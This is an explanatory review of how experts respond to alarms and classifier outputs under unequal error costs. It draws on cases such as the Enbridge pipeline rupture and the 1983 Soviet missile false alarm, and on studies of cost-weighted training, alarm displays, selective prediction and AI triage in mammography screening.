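Experts may also choose the high-risk class because a rule requires it. For *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021) spent 43 hours with 12 inspectors of used aircraft parts, watching them work and asking them to explain their decisions. The inspectors compare each defect with written tolerances, which depend on its type, size and location on the part. If a defect is in an area that the standards don't clearly define, the inspector must reject it.

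An inspector who follows this rule doesn't need to estimate a probability or weigh the consequences of errors. The team was still designing an automated inspection system, so the inspectors had no AI output to override. However, the designers had decided that a human would make the final decision on every part. If the finished system labelled a defect in an undefined area as acceptable, inspectors would have to override it however much they trusted it. The number of these overrides would measure how often the system's labels conflict with the rule, not how cautious the inspectors are.

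### Missed tremors and false earthquakes

Designers' opinions about error costs are not evidence of what operators do. In *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed (2025) worked on a detector for the small tremors that hydraulic fracturing causes. They state that a missed tremor is often worse than an occasional false alarm, but they didn't observe any operators. They also didn't build this opinion into the detector, because they chose its thresholds to maximise the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts a miss and a false alarm equally.

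They then changed the detector to accept a tremor only if the sensor's three directions of motion contribute enough to its score. In a test on 9,000 half-minute recordings, half of them with a tremor, this reduced misses from 186 to 140 and raised false alarms from 45 to 50. With those results, the change would be worthwhile even if a miss were only a ninth as bad as a false alarm. But tremors are much rarer in continuous monitoring, as Abdullin and colleagues point out. If one recording in 1,000 contained a tremor, the same change in error rates would add about 109 false alarms for each extra tremor caught. An operator would then need to know whether a miss is at least 109 times as bad as a false alarm, and knowing that it "often costs more" isn't enough to determine that.

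Analysts who monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty spend much of their time rejecting events proposed by an automatic system. The system proposes an event, which may be an earthquake or an explosion, when several seismic stations detect ground motion at about the same time. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 proposals from 2013 to 2023 with the bulletin that the analysts produced after reviewing them. More than 58% had no match in the bulletin. A match had to be within five degrees and one minute of the proposal, so a few of the unmatched proposals may be real events that the analysts moved by more than five degrees.

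The automatic system uses only the stations that detected something, while analysts also consider which other stations should have. If a nearby station records 90% of real events of the proposed size, it misses the other 10%. When there was no event, it almost always records nothing, so the lack of a detection is about ten times as likely if the proposed event is false. If two such stations record nothing, and their misses are independent, the combined evidence is about 100 to 1 against the event.

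If missing a real event is 20 times as bad as accepting a false one, an analyst who knows that 42% of proposals are real should dismiss one only on evidence at least 14 times as likely for a false event as for a real one. One silent station falls short of this threshold, but two exceed it. A high dismissal rate therefore doesn't show that analysts care little about misses.

Cohen and colleagues say that missing a real event is much more costly than proposing a false one. False events are still a burden because experts have to examine proposals one by one, which is slow and expensive, and this dataset alone contains more than 90 false events a day. The researchers therefore propose a classifier that screens proposals before the experts see them. Their best version removes 72% of false events when set to keep 95% of real ones. If the test year had the same mix of events as the whole dataset,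 the classifier removes about 20 false events for each real event it loses. At that ratio, screening is worthwhile only if losing a real event is less than about 20 times as costly as reviewing a false one, but Cohen and colleagues don't quantify the difference.

The dataset starts from the system's proposals, so it doesn't show how often analysts add an event that the system missed.

### The pipeline rupture at Marshall

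Control-room staff dismissed alarms during a 2010 pipeline accident, with serious consequences. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs the accident from interviews, system data and transcripts of control-room conversations.

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, an oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, as controllers in Edmonton, Canada, were completing a planned shutdown of the line. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. It came from software that compares the measured flow of oil with the flow a physical model predicts. An analyst who specialised in the software attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour that keeps the oil from filling the pipe. The alarm cleared minutes later, and the controllers stopped worrying. But these alarms always clear when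 the oil stops flowing, so this one would have cleared with or without a leak.

The night shift took over at about eight. Its shift lead and the new controller said later that nobody had told them about the leak alarm. The controller restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. A different analyst also attributed the alarm to column separation. Company procedure was to shut the line down if the problem lasted more than ten minutes, but a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and estimated that about 20 minutes would be enough. The controller pumped for an hour. Oil entered the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons arrived at the other end, and the pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. While pumping, the controller told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

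After the controller shut the line down, the shift lead called the supervisor on duty. The analyst told them the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation, and the supervisor approved another attempt. That attempt lasted half an hour and failed in the same way. "Something about this feels wrong," the controller said at the end of the shift.

At 10:16 a.m., the next shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager saw no need, because people would notice the smell of a rupture and nobody had phoned, and agreed to a third restart. Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17, before the controllers could restart the line, a gas company worker called to report oil running into a creek. The line had been broken for more than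 17 hours and had released about 843,000 gallons, 81% of it from the two restarts. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

Frequent false alarms help to explain the controllers' behaviour, as in the cry-wolf effect among airport screeners. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline-safety expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, estimates that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. An Enbridge analyst told investigators that three of the five calls in a typical shift were due to column separation. But this experience came from many pipelines and was a poor guide to this one. The software had raised only three such alarms on the line in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the flat ground makes column separation unlikely.

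The staff also had a good test of their explanation but ignored the result. If a vapour pocket had been the problem, about 20 minutes of pumping should have restored the pressure. When an hour of pumping did not, a leak became much more likely, and the missing oil was further evidence of one. The staff then repeated the test. Enbridge had introduced the ten-minute rule to prevent this kind of mistake after a rupture in 1991, when controllers had also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. One controller said that by 2010 staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

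The NTSB found that controllers could stop the flow without fear of repercussions, so fear of blame for a needless shutdown doesn't seem to be the explanation. The cost of checking can't have been the obstacle either. Even if the chance of a leak had been only 1%, and a leak had cost only a tenth as much as this one did, the expected loss would have been about $770,000, far more than it costs to send someone to look at the pipe.

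The night controller suspected a leak, and an operator at the receiving terminal said he had raised the possibility with both shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. The analyst's job was to assess the alarm, but the supervisor and shift leads also followed his advice on whether to restart. A study that recorded only the final decision would therefore have missed these two people's caution. This limits any claim about what "experts" do with a classifier, because in many control rooms the person who has doubts is not the one who decides.

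### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a missile alarm as false. His centre had to validate satellite warnings of an American missile attack before passing them to the main command centre. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the system reported one launch shortly after midnight and then four more. Petrov recorded the warning as a malfunction after about five minutes, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017).

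Forden and colleagues think high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which detect missile exhaust. As more clouds did so, the system reported more launches. If they are right, the same error caused all five reports, so the last four added little to the evidence for an attack.

Here a false alarm was a worse error than a miss, the reverse of the usual ranking, because acting on one could have started a nuclear war. A miss might also have been less harmful than it seems, because ground radars would have detected real missiles later in their flight and still left Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes.

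Petrov's private incentives favoured passing the warning on. In an article in the National Security Archive, he says he is certain that nobody would have criticised him for reporting an attack. Dismissing the warning led to an investigation, which he believed was meant to find a scapegoat. McLaughlin and Spiess model this kind of added penalty, but Petrov went against the system anyway.

His motive is harder to establish because he gave several reasons. He told people that nobody starts a war with five missiles, which is a judgement about the evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite system and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. In a 2016 interview quoted by GBH, he attributed the decision more to gut feeling than to logic, and said he had refused to be the cause of a third world war. So his accounts include private evidence, distrust of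 the system and the cost of a false alarm, three of the explanations that can't be distinguished from an override alone. The radar reason is also weaker than it sounds, because the radars were expected to see missiles about 15 minutes later than the satellites did. After five minutes, they would have shown nothing even during a real attack.

These accounts rest mainly on memory, and the 2016 interview took place 33 years after the event. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* notes that the Russian government had neither acknowledged nor denied the incident. Accounts also disagree about important facts. GBH reports that Petrov checked other satellites, which seemed to confirm the attack. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites took turns watching the missile fields, and the Soviet Union apparently added a backup with a different view only the following year. Peace Magazine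 reports that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, while Forden and colleagues call this possible. If it had, a response did not depend on Petrov's decision alone.

### Alarms that led to no investigation

Neither incident involved a modern AI classifier. Enbridge's software compared sensor readings with a physical model of the pipe, and the Soviet system was designed to detect bright infrared light. In both cases people had to decide how to respond to alarms, so the incidents provide little evidence about how experts treat a "safe" output. The one exception is that Enbridge's controllers were too easily reassured when an alarm cleared.

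Both cases are also well known because of how they ended or could have ended, which makes the habits behind them difficult to judge. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 in a year. The NTSB report doesn't include counts of the alarms that staff rightly dismissed or the times they shut a line down unnecessarily. If Marshall was the only real leak among these alarms, treating every alarm as a leak would have meant more than 1,000 needless emergency responses to catch one rupture. Doubting the first alarm may therefore have been a reasonable habit, at least when there were no other signs of a leak. The second restart is much harder to defend, because an hour of pumping had already failed to fill the pipe.

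## Tests of changes to the classifier, the display and the division of work

Besides retraining its controllers, a company in Enbridge's position can change the software that raises the alarms, the information on the screen, or the cases that people have to judge. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, but often with simulated people.

### Putting the cost ratio into the training

A designer who wants a classifier to miss fewer hazards can lower its operating threshold after training. Another common method is to build the cost ratio into training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are, and the designer can make errors on hazardous cases count for more, so that the costs can influence what the model learns. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this weighting produced worse models, even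 by the weighted measure it was meant to improve.

They tested it on two tasks. In one, a deep neural network identified diseases on chest X-rays. In the other, a transformer, a more recent type of network, sorted photographs from CIFAR, a standard set of test images. For each task they chose a class, such as pneumonia or cats, gave it 99 times the weight of any other class, and trained the model five times. They also trained the model five times with equal weights and applied the 99-to-1 ratio to its predictions afterwards. This adjustment multiplies the odds of the chosen class by 99, so a 1% probability of pneumonia becomes 50%, and 10% becomes 92%.

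| Class with extra weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after neutral training and adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in final classifications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
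| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

(Both losses use the 99-to-1 weights. The last column also counts a correct answer in the chosen class 99 times.)

For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five neutrally trained models had a lower loss than the best of the other five. The gains in final classifications are much smaller, because a better probability estimate often leads to the same classification. Only the last column matters for an operator who sees just "safe" or "high-risk".

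Autor and colleagues argue that the loss affects what a model learns as well as how it classifies. With a weight of 99, a model can get a low loss by giving pneumonia a high probability on all but the clearest images, and finer distinctions between images then reduce the loss very little. Suppose a group of X-rays has a 30% chance of showing pneumonia, and the model could learn a feature that splits the group evenly into images with a 10% chance and images with a 50% chance. Under the usual logarithmic loss, learning the feature reduces the average loss by 0.10. With 99-to-1 weights that have the same average, the reduction is only 0.008, about 13 times less, so training moves the model towards that feature much less.

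The effect depends on the probability. If the feature instead splits a group with a 1% chance into 0.1% and 1.9%, the weighted loss rewards learning it slightly more than the neutral loss does. Pneumonia had the largest loss reduction of the four chest conditions even though it was present in only 0.3% of the training images, and the example might suggest that weighted training does little harm when hazards are that rare. The theory explains why weighting can backfire, but it doesn't predict by how much.

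The adjustment after training is essential, because neutral training without it did worse on the weighted measures than weighted training did. The finding also comes from models that choose between many classes. Earlier studies of two-class models found that it made little difference whether costs were applied during training or afterwards, so a pipeline classifier that only separates leaking stretches from sound ones might lose little from weighted training.

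Neutral training also lets the expert take the model's probabilities at face value, if the model is well calibrated. A model trained with 99-to-1 weights outputs 50% when the real chance is 1%. A controller who read that as an even chance and then allowed for the cost of a miss would be counting that cost twice.

### Labels, graded alarms and probabilities

A display can show more than "safe" or "high-risk" without going as far as a percentage. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a bare label with a graded alarm in a simulated subway checkpoint. The bare label was "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the aid was less certain. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew which. Zhou planned these frequencies for 100 images with the 90% aid:

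| Message | Prohibited item | No prohibited item | Share with an item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

A person who used these messages well could benefit a lot. At a cost ratio of 20, someone with no other evidence should choose the high-risk class after every message except "Safe". This leads to 14 false alarms and one miss, for a total cost of 34 units. With the bare label, their best option is to follow the aid, which leads to seven false alarms and three misses, for a total cost of 67 units.

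The participants didn't get this benefit. With the 90% aid, their average d′ was 1.87 with the graded alarm, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone and about 2.8 for participants with the bare label. With the less reliable aids, d′ didn't differ significantly between the two displays. Zhou's instructions asked for accuracy and put no extra penalty on misses, and the analysis doesn't include the criterion, so it is unclear whether the graded alarm made participants more or less cautious.

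Zhou's study is weak evidence against graded alarms. Zhou recruited 21 participants but analysed data from only 18 graduate students, six for each level of reliability. One participant was excluded for being less accurate than the aid, and the other two exclusions are not explained. Excluding people for being less accurate than the aid makes human performance look better relative to it and makes the low average in the 90% group harder to interpret.

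*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a fuller display for computer-security analysts. It would show a calibrated probability, a marker of uncertainty and a recommendation based on the cost-minimising threshold, which is 9.1% at the paper's cost ratio of 10. The researchers compared it with two other displays on a public dataset of network traffic. With one of their two classifiers, the results were:

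| Display | Cut-off for escalating an alert | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Uncalibrated probability | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Calibrated probability with recommendation | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

These results are simulated, and no analyst saw any of the displays. The researchers represented each display by a fixed cut-off, so the table shows the value of a 9.1% threshold when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. A bare label that switched at 9.1% would have done about as well. The researchers assumed that analysts who see an uncalibrated probability wait for 70%. The paper includes a plan to test the displays on 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners.

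The proposed marker of uncertainty also has a flaw. It labels an alert highly uncertain if the probability is between 45% and 55%, and the display then recommends escalation even if the alert is below the 9.1% threshold. All these alerts are far above the threshold, so the marker never changes a recommendation. An alert with a 9% probability counts as having low uncertainty, even though a little extra evidence could change the decision.

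### Withholding doubtful outputs

Another option is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds an output that is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the expert. Evaluations of this method usually assume that the expert then decides as if there were no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

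The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause separately or together. For each cause, they decided whether to give the standard treatment. They assessed three patients without AI and then six with it, and for three of those six the AI was wrong about at least one cause. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so this filter was much better than one a hospital could build.

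For the predictions that the filter would withhold, the results were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate (needless treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Miss rate (no treatment when needed) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions removed 14 of the 15 percentage points that wrong predictions had added to the false-alarm rate, but none of the increase in misses. Clinicians missed significantly more high-risk patients when the AI deferred than they had without AI, although the deferral gave them no reason to think the patient was well. This is the opposite of what would be expected if clinicians habitually chose the high-risk class when in doubt.

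Withholding the wrong predictions seems better than showing them, because it greatly reduced false alarms and left misses about the same. But the results are also consistent with a small rise in misses. If half of the patients needed treatment and a miss were 14 times as bad as a false alarm, a true rise of one percentage point in misses would cancel the benefit.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The causes for which the AI did show a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. The miss rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience might therefore help, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced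 group was also older and included more physicians.

These results complicate the case for withholding in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. McLaughlin and Spiess consider an algorithm with a third, neutral output for uncertain cases. The expert learns from this output that the risk is intermediate, and can decide without the added blame for departing from a recommendation. They prove that a suitable three-way rule never does worse than the better of the expert alone and the algorithm alone.

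The proof requires the expert to interpret the neutral output correctly. At a cost ratio of 20, a designer following this idea would withhold the output when the probability of a leak is near 4.8%. A controller should then consider a leak about 20 times as likely as after the original classifier's "safe" output, which misses a leak once in 442 times. If controllers responded like the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, they might find the missing output reassuring. That experiment doesn't test the proposal directly, because it withheld wrong predictions rather than borderline ones.

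### A simulation of one-sided acceptance

Withholding predictions has different effects if clinicians accept only AI predictions that are worse than their own. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, took clinicians' real decisions from emergency-department records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital, and simulated how the clinicians would respond to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. They always accepted such a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time otherwise.

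At triage, the AI predicted death or intensive care. At discharge, it predicted a return to the emergency department within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, was meant to identify and hide poor predictions. The table shows how well each arrangement ranked patients by risk. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Poor predictions hidden (three auditors) |
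| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions removed at least half of the AI's benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, accepting the AI's warnings made their decisions worse, and hiding poor predictions undid most or all of the damage. In Boston, the clinicians would still have done better without any AI. An auditor is therefore most useful where there is least reason to use the AI, although at Vanderbilt the best one raised performance slightly above that of the clinicians alone.

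The scores do not include the cost ratio. Clinicians who accept only bad news from the classifier raise more false alarms but miss fewer cases, so showing every prediction might be worthwhile at discharge if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. The records can also make justified caution look like a mistake, because urgent treatment may have prevented the outcome the clinician feared.

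Two of the simulation's assumptions conflict with experiments. Brown and colleagues based one-sided acceptance on earlier studies of clinicians' fear of lawsuits and their reluctance to use predictions that seemed too low. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate but always kept acceptance one-sided. The simulation also assumes that clinicians act as they would without AI when a prediction is hidden from them. That assumption failed in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, though it might hold better if clinicians weren't told that predictions were being hidden.

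### Two thresholds with a reviewer in between

All these displays leave the expert to judge every case. An organisation can instead set two thresholds and let the classifier decide the clear cases. The classifier labels a case "safe" if its score is below the lower threshold and "high-risk" if it is above the upper one, and a person reviews the rest.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) examines how to set the thresholds when an organisation can review only a limited number of cases. It assumes a perfect reviewer and tests the method on simulated scores. Reviewing the cases with a probability closest to 50% produces the most correct decisions, because the classifier is most likely to be wrong on those cases.

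Unequal error costs change which cases are most worth reviewing. Suppose a missed high-risk case costs 20 units, a false alarm costs 1 unit, and p is the probability that a case is high-risk. A perfect review then saves the expected cost of the better automatic decision, which is the smaller of 20p and 1 − p. At a probability of 50%, the saving is 0.5 units, because labelling the case high-risk is already a good decision. The saving is highest at a probability of 4.8%, where it is 0.95 units. A company that reviewed the traces closest to 50% would use its reviewers where they help less and automatically clear traces that were worth reviewing. Muric and Minton mention cost weights as a possible extension but don't pursue it.

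Real reviewers also make mistakes. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, include this in the expected cost of a referral:

cost of referral = C_review + e × [p × C_miss + (1 − p) × C_FA]

Here C_review is the cost of the review and e is the reviewer's error rate. Suppose an engineer's review of a pressure trace costs 0.2 units and the engineer is wrong 5% of the time. If the probability of a leak is 3%, labelling the trace "safe" has an expected cost of 0.60, raising the alarm costs 0.97 and a referral costs 0.28. If the probability is 60%, the alarm costs 0.40 and a referral 0.82, so the company should send a crew without asking the engineer. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives the range in which a referral is the cheapest choice:

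| Reviewer's error rate | Refer when the probability of a leak is |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% to 80% |
| 5% | 1.3% to 38% |
| 20% | 2.5% to 12.5% |
| 40% | Never |

The reviewer's errors lower the upper threshold much more than they raise the lower one. When a leak is likely, the main danger is that the reviewer wrongly clears the alarm, an error that costs 20 units. So more alarms should go straight to a crew when reviewers are less reliable.

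The range of traces worth reviewing also depends on the reviewer's criterion. At a neutral criterion, the earlier expert with a d′ of 2 misses 16% of leaks and raises false alarms on 16% of sound stretches, and should then review traces between 2% and 16%. With a criterion of −1, the same expert misses only 2% of leaks but raises false alarms on half of the sound stretches, and the range becomes 3.5% to 33%. In practice, the engineer's error rate is also likely to be higher for referred cases, since a trace that is ambiguous to the classifier may be ambiguous to the engineer.

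Singh and colleagues tested a referral method on 15 public datasets, including dangerous rock bursts in mines and air-pressure failures in trucks. Their method starts from conformal prediction, which lists every class that it can't rule out for a case. The standard version guarantees that the list includes the true class for at least 90% of cases overall, but it can still omit the true class for most of the rare cases. On average, it listed the rare class for only 30.5% of the cases in that class. For truck failures, the figure was under 1% with some models. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised the average to 92.2%. So a buyer who reads "90% coverage" should ask whether it applies to the hazardous cases.

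The method refers a case to a person unless exactly one class is on the list. At a cost ratio of 10, the version that accounts for costs reduced the cost of errors from 0.340 to 0.021 units per case, but it referred 72% of cases to do so. Dividing the saving by the share referred gives a break-even review cost of about 0.44 false alarms. The paper also reports a 38.6% saving when a review costs 0.5, but that comparison uses 0.510, not 0.340, as the cost without referrals.

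These results are simulated, and no person reviewed any cases. When the method consulted a reviewer, it looked up the true answer, sometimes with errors added. The savings held as long as the simulated reviewer's error rate was below 18%, but the airport screeners and clinicians in earlier experiments often had higher error rates on difficult cases.

### Dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

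Breast screening has the most evidence on dividing work. In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements: radiologists read every mammogram, AI reads every mammogram, or AI handles the routine ones and delegates the rest to radiologists. They calculated that delegation could cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than relying on radiologists alone, using data from a contest in which AI systems tried to match radiologists. According to *Cost Efficient Mammography Sharing Tasks Between AI and Radiologists*, a summary of the study, delegation was cheapest in most scenarios, especially when the AI was reliable and cancer was moderately common. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for chest X-rays also favoured dividing the cases.

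These savings were calculated from past data, but a prospective trial has since tested a similar arrangement on 31,301 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, excluding low-risk examinations from human reading reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detections rose by 15% and recalls by almost as much. The additional recalls therefore found cancer about as often as recalls normally do, which is a good result for a more cautious system.

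Under this arrangement, nobody can cautiously override the AI when it has cleared an examination. In the German programme, such overrides found cancer in 20 women, with about 94 needless recalls for each of them. Whether to give up these overrides depends on how much weight a programme gives to a missed cancer. Economic models also differ on the best division of work. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, screening savings were largest when one radiologist read the examinations with the highest AI scores and AI alone handled the others. But this cut the health benefit of introducing AI from 10.8 to 5.2 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). *Cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced breast cancer screening in Iran* used a simulation and found it better for AI and a radiologist to read every mammogram together, because AI triage followed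 by a radiologist missed more cancers.

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, reached a different conclusion for the UK. They also used a simulation, but with data from a large prospective trial. Replacing both human readers of mammograms with AI saved £159.55 per woman invited and slightly improved health, by 0.00009 QALYs. Replacing only one reader saved £31.07 and gained 0.00019 QALYs. Compared with using AI alone, keeping one human reader would therefore cost about £1.3 million per additional QALY, far above the study's threshold of £20,000.
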